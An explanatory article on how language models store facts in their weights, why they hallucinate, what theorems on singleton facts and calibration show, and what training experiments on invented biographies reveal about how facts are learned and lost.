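# How reliable are the facts stored in a language model's parameters?

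## What it means for a model to store a fact

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. After training on enough text, it can also answer factual questions without consulting a document. Many of its answers are right, but the false ones can read exactly like the right ones. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports how three widely used chatbots answered the question "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025, without searching the web. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", supposedly a fund on the New York Stock Exchange. All three were wrong, and Claude's answer does not fit the initials. One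 correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain, and the chatbots could also have replied "I don't know".

### Parameters, training and generation

A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that are set during training and determine its output. Google's Gemma 3 models, which are small by current standards, have between 1 billion and 27 billion of them. No single parameter stands for a single fact. According to teaching material from the University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows*, most of a network's neurons, the small units that combine many inputs into one output, seem to take part in several features at once. This is one reason nobody can tell what a model knows just by looking at its parameters.

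Developers set the parameters in stages. The first, pretraining, uses a very large body of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* (2025) gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's continuations are close to random early in training, but after millions of sentences it assigns most of the probability to words such as "right", "around" and "back".

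In symbols, the model gives a text of n tokens the probability

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁),

and pretraining minimises the average of −log p over the training texts. A token that the model had given a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7 on this measure, and one that it had given 0.01 costs about 4.6. The penalty depends only on which token came next. Nothing in the procedure labels a statement true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out. A fact enters the weights because it helps to predict text: a model that expects "London" after "Alan Turing was born in" pays less on every biography of Turing. Kalai and colleagues prove that this objective creates pressure towards false output even when the training text contains no errors.

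Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers further adjust the same parameters, using example instructions and people's preferences between answers. This stage shapes tone and format and can teach a model to decline questions.

When someone asks a question, the parameters normally stay fixed. The program computes a probability for each possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the pick is partly random, the same question can produce different answers. OpenAI's researchers asked a popular chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. Once ChatGPT's answer about PGGB included the word "Polynomial", the later words only had to be likely continuations of it. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but they generate that reasoning in the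 same way.

### Stored facts and supplied facts

OpenAI describes its models as "learning machines, not databases" in *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) and maintains that they keep no copies of their training text. It was defending its use of other people's writing and personal data, so it had a reason to stress the point. It concedes that models rarely repeat training text, and that when they do, it is mostly text that appeared many times. Models can state facts whether or not they keep copies, so "storing" a fact needs a definition that does not depend on finding a copy.

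Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, define storing a fact by the model's behaviour. A model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it in a context like the one where it appeared in training. To test this, they give the model a Wikipedia passage that stops just before the key name, collect eight responses, and require more than half of the gradable ones to be right. They also try a version that ends in a direct question, and success on either task is enough. A model *knows* the fact only if it also passes four questions without the passage, two wordings in each direction. For example, a model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) but not which famous band first played there.

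Across 2,150 facts, versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98%, yet without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. When the tested models reasoned first, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not give directly. These figures probably overstate the models' reliability for many practical purposes, because every fact came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training, and the researchers left out facts that change over time. A wrong answer therefore does not prove that the fact is missing from the weights, and a model that answers correctly once may still fail when the question is reworded.

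A model can also get a fact from text supplied with the question, such as a contract the user pastes in or a web page a search tool inserts. This text enters the context window, the input from which the model generates its answer, and does not change the parameters. A reader can check the answer against the supplied text, whereas a fact stored in the parameters comes with no record of its source.

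Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, argue that a usable record should include its content, the conditions under which it holds, its sources, and its status, meaning how certain it is and whether someone observed or inferred it. They write that once training has put the content into parameters, the conditions and sources are no longer attached to it. They also caution that having a document in the context window does not show that the answer depends on it. A model given a contract, for example, can still answer from its weights.

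### Wrong, missing and outdated answers

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. The word remains the common term in research papers, though many researchers dislike it. The computer scientist Mary Shaw objects that it treats a program as a person and makes plain errors sound like quirks. Others prefer "confabulation", the term in IEEE's *Large language models*, although it also comes from psychology. The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater chose "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth, because they think even a model's true statements are true by accident.

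A model abstains when it says that it does not know the answer. Counting abstentions separately from wrong answers changes how models compare. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its o4-mini model abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. Ranking by correct answers alone puts o4-mini ahead, though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

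Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Kalai and colleagues use the standard comparison with a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A forecaster who gives the long-run average every morning is also calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Similarly, when a well-calibrated model gives its answers 80% confidence, about one in five will be wrong, and the confidence level doesn't show which ones.

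A model can give a false answer that used to be true. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates this "stale recall" from invention. The usual warning against it is the knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives June 2026 as the "reliable" cutoff, the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", for a model released on 1 September. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same month for the newer Fable 5.2, so a newer model does not necessarily hold newer facts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for that model.

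*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found that the effective cutoff differs between the sources within one model's training data, and is often far from the reported date. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured cutoffs by asking models 1,713 questions about news events and finding the date at which the answers suddenly got worse. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the paper gives a declared cutoff of July 2024, but the drop came at September 2023. When asked, the model gave September 2021, so asking a model how recent its facts are is evidently a poor way to find out.

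A model can also answer with an old fact when it has stored a newer one. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which absorbed many local units into others. In one set of questions about absorbed units, 12 of 16 models gave only the old unit in 89–100% of their answers when the prompt contained no date. Most models appeared up to date when the question named the reform, so the newer fact was in their weights even though they gave the older one by default.

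### Weights compared with a database

Anyone who keeps records needs to look things up, learn that something is absent, trace an entry to its source, and correct or delete it. A database supports all five operations directly.

| Operation | Database | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a record | Returns the stored entry | Yield a prediction, which can vary with wording and chance |
| Return "no record" | Happens whenever the search finds nothing | Possible only as a learned response, which may fail to appear |
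| Name the source | A field can hold it | Have no such field; a citation is more generated text |
| Correct an entry | Overwrites one field | Need retraining, or an edit that may not reach related facts |
| Delete an entry | Removes one row | Have no separate row; removal can damage other facts |

*Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) similarly compares GPT-3, a model from 2020, with Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain. GPT-3 correctly gave London as Alan Turing's birthplace, with 83% confidence. But nobody could list the facts in GPT-3 or check whether this one was among them. They could only prompt the model and see what probability it gave.

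Wikidata explicitly records that Alan Turing never married, but GPT-3 completed "Alan Turing married" with "Sara Lavington". Language models now sometimes decline to answer, as the abstention rates on SimpleQA show, whereas *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (2023) could still describe them as always guessing, even about things they had never learned. But a model produces "I don't know" through the same token-by-token prediction as its answers, while a database returns "no record" because a search found nothing. None of the three chatbots asked the PGGB question said they didn't know.

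The lack of sources for a model's facts is harder to fix. GPT-3 gave Warrington as the town where Turing died, but he died in Wilmslow. Razniewski and colleagues suspected that the error came from reports about a memorial plaque to Turing at 2 Warrington Crescent in London. They could not confirm this, because training combines the influence of many texts in the same parameters without recording which text contributed what.

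Gao and colleagues describe newer methods that write thousands of individual facts into a model's weights. These edits do not update facts that follow from them, so a corrected model can still give answers that assume the old fact. Facts learned in pretraining can also interfere with new ones. Doc-to-LoRA, a method that converts a document into a small set of extra weights, was less accurate on facts that contradicted the original training when the model already leaned strongly towards the old answer. Its accuracy on these facts fell from 68% to 16% as that leaning grew stronger. Deleting a fact can also damage facts connected to it. *The Curse of Popularity* (2024) reports experiments that removed chosen facts from models trained on artificial networks of facts, then checked the effect on connected facts. Deleting facts about popular entities, those with many connections, did the most damage.

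Databases also have gaps. Wikidata listed only the French citizenship of the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who is also American. GPT-3 correctly named several of Turing's colleagues, a relation that the major knowledge bases did not record. A model's weights hold far more facts than anyone would have entered into a database by hand, which is why people consult them despite the five difficulties.

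An organisation that wants to act on such an answer needs to know whether it is true, where it came from, and how an error would be discovered. All three mattered when Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model relied on outdated American standards with higher, less protective thresholds. It did not mention that 15 micrograms had become the European Union's limit in February 2024, and it did not warn that its information might be out of date. A safety officer would have found no reason in the answer to check it, and could have discovered the error only by looking up the current rules.

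## Mathematical results on why models make facts up

Outdated or false training text can explain some wrong answers, such as Llama's about lead in the blood. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model would make errors even without such text by comparing the task of generating valid statements with that of judging whether a given statement is valid. Their proof extends decades of statistical results on errors in yes-or-no judgements to text generation.

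### From judging statements to generating them

The proof divides a finite set of plausible statements into valid ones (V) and errors (E), where |V| and |E| are the number of statements in each group. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text follows a probability distribution p that gives errors zero probability. The trained model generates each statement x with probability q(x). Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to statements in E.

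Now imagine a test of judgement. Half of the test statements come from the training distribution, so they are valid, and the other half are random picks from E. Any language model can take this test without further training, using a simple rule: label a statement valid if q(x) is above 1/|E|, and invalid otherwise. If the rule mislabels a share m of the test statements, then

err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ,

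where δ measures one kind of miscalibration. A model whose probabilities do not separate valid statements from invalid ones must therefore generate false ones, at a rate of at least about twice m.

The proof treats the two sides of the threshold separately. Above it, the rule's mistakes are false statements that the model generates with probability greater than 1/|E|. Each of them makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates each one more than twice as often as it appears in the test.

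Below the threshold, the rule's mistakes are valid statements to which the model gives little probability. Valid statements make up half of the test, so doubling the share of these mistakes gives the share of real training text that falls below the threshold. A calibrated model puts about the same share of its own output there, within δ. Very little of that output can be valid, because there are only |V| valid statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors. Adding the results for statements above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

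If a person's birthday never appeared in training and "I don't know" is not an option, a model that spreads its guesses evenly gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule labels every date invalid. The only date it mislabels is the true one, which makes m one half. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

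The same argument works for answers to questions. The middle term then becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. This ratio is tiny for birthdays, but for a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer, it is large enough to make the bound trivial. Kalai and colleagues cover that case with a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions.

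### Why pretraining keeps δ small

δ is the absolute difference between q(T), the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the threshold, and p(T), the share of real training text that consists of those statements. Requiring a small δ is weaker than requiring calibration in the weather forecaster's sense, because δ compares two totals at a single threshold. The model that guesses evenly among 365 dates has a δ of zero, although it has no information about which date is correct.

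Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because a model with a large δ has an easy way to lower its penalty. Suppose 70% of the model's output lies above the threshold but only 60% of the training text does. Multiply all the probabilities above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. The average penalty changes by

−p(T) × ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1) × q(T)).

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is q(T) − p(T), which is 0.10 here. Lowering s slightly would therefore reduce the penalty, so training has not yet reached a minimum. Any model flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment should end up with a small δ.

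A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood, which is consistent with the theorem. If the training text always gives the date, such a model puts all of its probability on a response that never appears in the text, so its δ is 1 and the lower bound drops below zero. But it also predicts the training text very poorly, so pretraining would not produce it.

Some evidence suggests that real models follow this pattern. OpenAI's September 2025 preprint of the work reproduces calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers. The charts measure confidence in the options A to D, which is related to δ but not the same.

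### Facts that appear only once

The theorem gives a number only if m is known. Kalai and colleagues work out m for arbitrary facts, which no pattern in the data would help to predict. Birthdays are close to arbitrary, since knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict the next person's. In their model, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list of candidates, and the training text sometimes gives that answer and sometimes "I don't know".

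The important quantity is the share of questions that concern facts missing from the training text. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate this share, and the statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953. The chance that the next item drawn will be new is roughly the number of items seen exactly once so far, divided by the total number of draws.

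To see why, take a fact that accounts for a share r of all mentions. The chance that it is absent from N random mentions is (1 − r)ᴺ, so its expected contribution to the missing share is r(1 − r)ᴺ. The chance that it appears exactly once is N × r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹. Dividing by N gives its expected contribution to the fraction of mentions whose fact appears only once, r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹. The two contributions differ only by the factor 1 − r, which is almost 1 for a rare fact, and common facts add almost nothing to either total. Across all facts, the expected totals differ by at most 1/N.

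The singleton rate, sr, applies this estimate to training text. It is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N.

The remaining step is to find m for the unanswered questions. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model's output cannot depend on answers that were absent from its training, so one may imagine drawing those answers after training has finished. Suppose the rule labels k of the 365 possible dates valid for some person. It will then reject the true date with probability 1 − k/365, and accept a random wrong date with probability k/365 on average. Half of the test consists of true dates and half of wrong ones, so the average error is exactly one half, whatever k is. Doubling it, as the theorem does, gives back the whole missing share. With allowances for chance, the result is that

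err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with a probability of at least 99%. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with N covers the luck of the draw, both in which facts reached the training text and in what the missing answers turned out to be.

Suppose sr is 0.20, each birthday question has 364 wrong answers, N is 100 million and δ is zero. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.4, so the third term is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or about 0.015. Subtracting both terms from 0.20 gives a minimum error rate of about 18%. The informal version of the result, that a 20% singleton rate means at least 20% hallucination, leaves out these corrections.

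The theorem also gives an upper bound, which shows that the lower bound is nearly as high as it could be. Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen. On other questions, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. With 99% probability, its error rate is at most sr − sr/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√N. In the birthday example, the two bounds depend on N as follows.

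| Training examples (N) | No calibrated model can do better than | Some calibrated model does at least as well as |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | No limit (the formula is negative) | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of the people mentioned, so a rate of 0.20 with 100 million examples means the text gives the birthdays of 20 million people exactly once each. The 0.20 is an illustration, not a measurement from a real training set. Training text constantly repeats country capitals, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them, and models rarely get them wrong.

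### The original theorem and a later extension

The link between hallucination and facts that appear only once in training comes from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). The paper's example is a sentence about somebody eating a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. People write sentences like this, so a good predictor of text should give them a fair amount of probability, but nearly every one that a model invents will be false. If half of the sentences of this kind appear exactly once in training, a calibrated model should be wrong in about half of those it generates.

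Their bound has the same form. With 99% probability, the hallucination rate is at least the share of facts seen once, minus the miscalibration, minus 300 times the ratio of true statements to possible false ones, minus 7/√n for n training documents. It covers a model that generates text freely. The later paper added questions and the option to abstain. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) confirmed in experiments that hallucination rises with the share of facts seen once.

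More training text may not solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala note that many kinds of data follow power laws, in which a few items are very common and a great many are rare. In such data, the fraction of items that appear exactly once often stays about the same as the collection grows, because new text repeats some of these items but also introduces others.

Because the bound subtracts miscalibration, making a model badly calibrated lowers it. But Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that this avoids hallucination only if the model also stops saying new things. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data, and prove that in Kalai and Vempala's setting, innovation leads to hallucination with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated. Suppose a billion plausible statements are absent from the training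 data, at most a million of them are true, and nothing in the data indicates which. Any new statement from the model then has at most a one in a thousand chance of being true. The result depends heavily on that last condition. For example, a model can correctly state a sum it has never seen, because arithmetic follows rules.

### Why fabricated references need a different explanation

The singleton bound does not predict invented books and articles, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Authors and publishers want their work noticed, so a title usually appears in many places, such as the author's web page and CV, library indexes, and other papers' reference lists. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low. Kalai and Vempala concluded that pretraining creates no statistical need to invent references, and suggested that models may lack the capacity to store them all.

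Kalai and colleagues blame a poor model of the data, meaning either that no setting of the parameters could represent the facts well or that training failed to find a good one. They write that a network stores publication titles less well than a database filled from the same training text. Their first theorem also covers poor models. If even the best available setting of the parameters misjudges a share m of the test statements, the model's error rate is at least about 2m, however often each fact appeared in the training text.

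They illustrate this with trigram models, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of" to predict the next word. Those two words don't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" is correct, so if both openings are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time. More training text would not help. A modern example is counting letters. OpenAI reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which spelled out the word before answering, correctly counted one. Models receive the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so most of its letters don't appear separately.

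Limited capacity can also produce confident errors about facts that the model has seen. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a program that has seen every true item on a list, such as a set of valid ID numbers, and must later recognise them using limited memory. They prove that, under the usual logarithmic penalty, the best use of the memory is to give every true item high confidence and some false items the same high confidence, so the program's confidence cannot distinguish between them.

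They also calculate that when true items are very rare among the plausible ones, a program that recognises all the true items but wrongly accepts a share ε of the false ones needs about log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per true item. Keeping ε to 1% takes about 6.6 bits per true item, and keeping it to 0.1% takes about 10. Each halving of ε takes one more bit. If there are a million real references among a trillion plausible ones, a program that accepts 0.1% of the false references will accept about a billion of them.

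Guo and Li found the predicted pattern in small networks trained on random strings and in language models fine-tuned on real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. This makes limited memory a good but unproven explanation for fabricated references. Their programs judge items they are given, whereas a chatbot has to produce a reference itself. The memory available for one kind of fact is also hard to determine, because the same parameters must also store grammar, reasoning and everything else the model learns.

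### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its design or training data. They represent the truth as a function f that assigns one correct output to every possible input, and they define a model as hallucinating if its output differs from f's on at least one input.

The proof uses diagonalisation, the method with which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others:

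1. List all the models in question, including every stage of their training, as model 0, model 1, model 2 and so on.
2. List all possible inputs in the same way.
3. Define the correct output for input 0 as something other than what model 0 produces, the correct output for input 1 as something other than what model 1 produces, and so on.

Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one input. If we instead define the correct output for input i to differ from the outputs of all the models from 0 to i, each model is wrong about infinitely many inputs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, a 2025 paper, repeats the argument and also concludes that hallucination is inevitable.

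The proof is sound, but it does little to explain errors about birthdays or court cases, because its "truth" is a function built specifically to contradict the models. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not account for errors on problems a model can solve. It also does not apply to models that use outside information, such as a database.

The most direct reply to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable is that a model can abstain. The formal definition allows exactly one correct output for each input, so "I don't know" usually counts as a hallucination. Most people don't use the word that way, and Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. OpenAI gives a slightly more useful counterexample: a program that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It can give the chemical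 symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and it never makes anything up. OpenAI therefore rejects the claim of inevitability, because models can abstain when uncertain. Kalai and Vempala, despite their paper's title, had also warned against reading their theorem as proof that hallucinations are inevitable.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply without relying on abstention. They point out that a model can be wrong on infinitely many inputs and still hardly ever be wrong. If the number 0 comes up with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, and so on, then infinitely many numbers are above 20, but together they come up less than once in a million draws on average. They prove that enough error-free training data can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small.

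The proof by Suzuki and colleagues does not offer a practical way to build a better chatbot, however, because it uses a program that memorises every short input together with its answer. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space already gives about 4 × 10²⁸ possible inputs of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of data can be huge, and say they aimed only to show that the diagonal argument cannot explain the errors people meet in practice.

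The inevitability argument is more useful for tasks that take too much computation. There are 2ⁿ strings of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, so a model whose running time grows more slowly than 2ⁿ cannot list them all once n is large enough, however much training data it has. But looking up a birthday needs almost no computation, so this limit does not explain why models get birthdays wrong.

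The program with the database avoids errors by abstaining, but it answers very few questions. Another branch of theory studies a related trade-off between avoiding invalid output and achieving breadth, which means covering the full range of valid output. In its basic setting, an algorithm sees examples from an unknown language, defined as a set of valid strings, and must generate new strings from that set. Panigrahi and Wei (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, let the algorithm keep making errors forever, but at a limited rate. They prove that some collections of languages can be generated only when the permitted error rate rises, and that this holds at every level of breadth. These languages are abstract sets, so the result gives no error rate for English text.

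### Applying the theorems to a finished chatbot

The singleton bound assumes that each fact can be written in only one way and that the training text contains no mistakes. Neither is true of real text, and relaxing these assumptions should raise the error rate. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when a fact has several wordings, and a model can also repeat falsehoods from its training data.

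Other assumptions could make the bound too high. Many facts are partly predictable. For example, a person's name is some evidence of where they were born. A model that learns such patterns will guess correctly more often than the theorem allows for. Kalai and Vempala make the same point using people who eat the same lunch every day. The theorem also assumes the training text is a series of independent random draws, but developers remove duplicates, which changes how many facts appear exactly once.

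It also assumes that people ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it. Someone who asks only about capital cities will see far fewer errors than the average, and a genealogist who asks about people known from a single obituary will see far more.

Calibration is the most important assumption, because post-training can break it. In the birthday example, a calibration error δ of 0.18 is enough to reduce the minimum error rate to zero. OpenAI also concludes that, where the theorem applies, a model that makes no errors must be badly calibrated in this sense. Post-training that teaches a model to say "I don't know" about obscure birthdays would break calibration in this way. Post-training can also encourage guessing, if developers choose models by tests that reward it.

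The theorems therefore cannot give the error rate of any post-trained product. For example, no singleton rate would have predicted the gap in errors between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA. Even knowing the singleton rate for a topic and the finished model's δ would give only a minimum error rate, and the actual rate could be much higher. Estimating δ also takes samples of the training text and access to the model's probabilities, which a customer of a commercial chatbot rarely has. To find out how often a product is wrong, an organisation has to test it on the kinds of questions its staff will ask.

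## Training experiments on how facts are learned and lost

The singleton bound is based on how often a fact appears in the training text, but frequency is not enough. Experiments in which researchers write that text themselves show that a model can be trained on a fact more than a thousand times, reproduce the sentence that contains it, and still be unable to answer a question about it.

When a model trained on ordinary web text can state where Abraham Lincoln was born, we can't tell whether it learned this from a biography or from the same question and answer in its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, removed this ambiguity by inventing 100,000 people and training models only on text about them.

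### Invented biographies

Each invented person has a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer, and the city where they work. A program draws the attributes largely at random and writes one sentence for each, using one of about 50 templates. One biography starts "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." The researchers trained a small model (124 million parameters) on the biographies of all 100,000 people. They then fine-tuned it (continued its training on a narrower set of examples) with questions and answers about half of the people. They tested it on questions about the other half, so it could have learned those answers only from the biographies.

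The model was first trained on one biography per person, with the sentences always in the same order. Given the start of a biography, it predicted the first token of each attribute with more than 99% accuracy, yet it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, answering 33% correctly. A model with 682 million parameters also failed the test after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

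Training on five biographies per person, with different wording and sentence order, raised accuracy to 96.6%. Accuracy was only 41% when the five biographies differed in wording but kept the same sentence order, and 70% when they used the same six sentences in different orders.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict an attribute from the network's internal values at a given point in the text. With one biography per person, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had linked the employer to all the details before it. It had learned that someone born on this date, in this city, who went to this university, works at Meta. A question supplies only the name, which isn't enough for the model to recall the employer. In the model trained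 on five varied biographies per person, probes predicted all six attributes almost perfectly right after the name.

Web text repeats facts about famous people in many forms, which helps explain why chatbots can answer questions about Lincoln. A person or product with a single web page is closer to the one-biography case, though the 9.7% figure overstates the problem. Adding varied biographies for some people also improved answers about people who had only one. Including questions in the training data from the start raised accuracy to 86.6%, even with single biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend that developers rewrite rare but important documents in several ways before pretraining, because fine-tuning often can't fix the problem later.

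### How many bits a parameter holds

Invented facts also let researchers measure how much a model stores. A fact drawn from n equally likely possibilities contains log₂ n bits of information. The birth dates cover 200 years of 12 months with 28 days each, or 67,200 possibilities, which is about 16 bits. An employer drawn from 263 companies adds 8 bits. The work city adds none, because it is always the city where the employer has its headquarters. A person's attributes total about 47 bits, plus a few for the name.

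In a later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models of many sizes on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They calculated the minimum number of bits each model must have stored to predict the facts as well as it did. The result was about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At those rates, a model with 100 million parameters could store the biographies of three to four million people in the first case and fewer than two million in the second.

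Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. The estimate assumes clean training text in which each fact appears about 1,000 times. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a marker such as "wikipedia.org" in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

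Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, by instead measuring how much models memorise of random token strings, which contain no patterns to learn. They calculated how much a trained model helped to compress each string. If a string takes 1,000 bits to write down but only 600 with the help of the model's predictions, the model has memorised 400 bits of it. They enlarged the training set until the total memorised stopped growing, and took that maximum as the model's capacity. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

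*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but they measure different things. The lower figure is for facts that a model can recognise in new wording, and the higher one is for exact strings. The figure also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to very small networks that had to memorise random labels, and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

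| Experiment | What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 appearances | Attributes of invented people | About 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 appearances | Attributes of invented people | About 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings of tokens | About 3.6 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | About 0.8 |

Even the highest figure leaves little room for exact memory of the training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about one bit for every 500 tokens. In their experiments with real text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then increasingly replaced this memory with general patterns. A model can use such patterns to produce a plausible book title, but not to tell whether the book exists.

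### When confident errors appear

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed a model with 44 million parameters as it learned invented biographies. They tested it on sentences it had not seen about people it had seen, so that exact memory of a sentence wouldn't help. Learning went through three phases:

1. The model quickly learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace was.
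2. Its performance then stopped improving, at the level of an ideal predictor that knows these statistics but nothing about any individual. The more people there were, the longer this plateau lasted, in nearly direct proportion.
3. It began to link individual names to their attributes.

During the plateau, the network develops the attention patterns it needs for recall. Attention, the part of the network that determines which earlier words influence a prediction, must learn to use the person's name. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, the new model had no plateau.

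They also tested the model on people who were not in the training text. Before the third phase, its predictions about these unseen people roughly followed the general statistics, which is the best anyone could do. At that stage it resembled the even guesser in the theory's birthday example. As soon as it began to learn facts about people in the training set, it also began to give confident wrong answers about unseen people, though it was still less confident about them than about people it had seen.

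Miao and Kearns tested the singleton theory in a study that Kalai and colleagues cite as largely supporting it. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on film facts such as actor, title and director. They varied the share of facts that appeared only once by repeating some facts more than others. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. A rate below the singleton share is consistent with the theory, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. The exact relationship varied so much between models and datasets that they did not try to derive a formula for predicting error rates.

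They then fine-tuned four small language models on 10,000 invented biographies. In one of them, T5-small, they deliberately worsened calibration by repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. Hallucinations fell by about 40%, because the model became more likely to generate facts it had learned well. The same late repetition increased hallucinations in two GPT-2 models, but repeating examples early reduced them by 8–10%. Repetition can also make a model bring up the repeated facts too often. Kalai and Vempala, who proved the original theorem, appear to have reviewed the paper, since the journal lists reviewers with their initials and employers, so a replication by an unconnected group would be valuable.

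### From invented people to web text

These experiments are more controlled than ordinary training but less realistic. The biography models have at most about a billion parameters. Most of the facts are independent of one another, no source contradicts another, and the templates always put the name before the attribute. Real people share names and change jobs, and newspapers sometimes get facts about them wrong. The percentages therefore don't carry over to commercial chatbots, though the mechanisms may.

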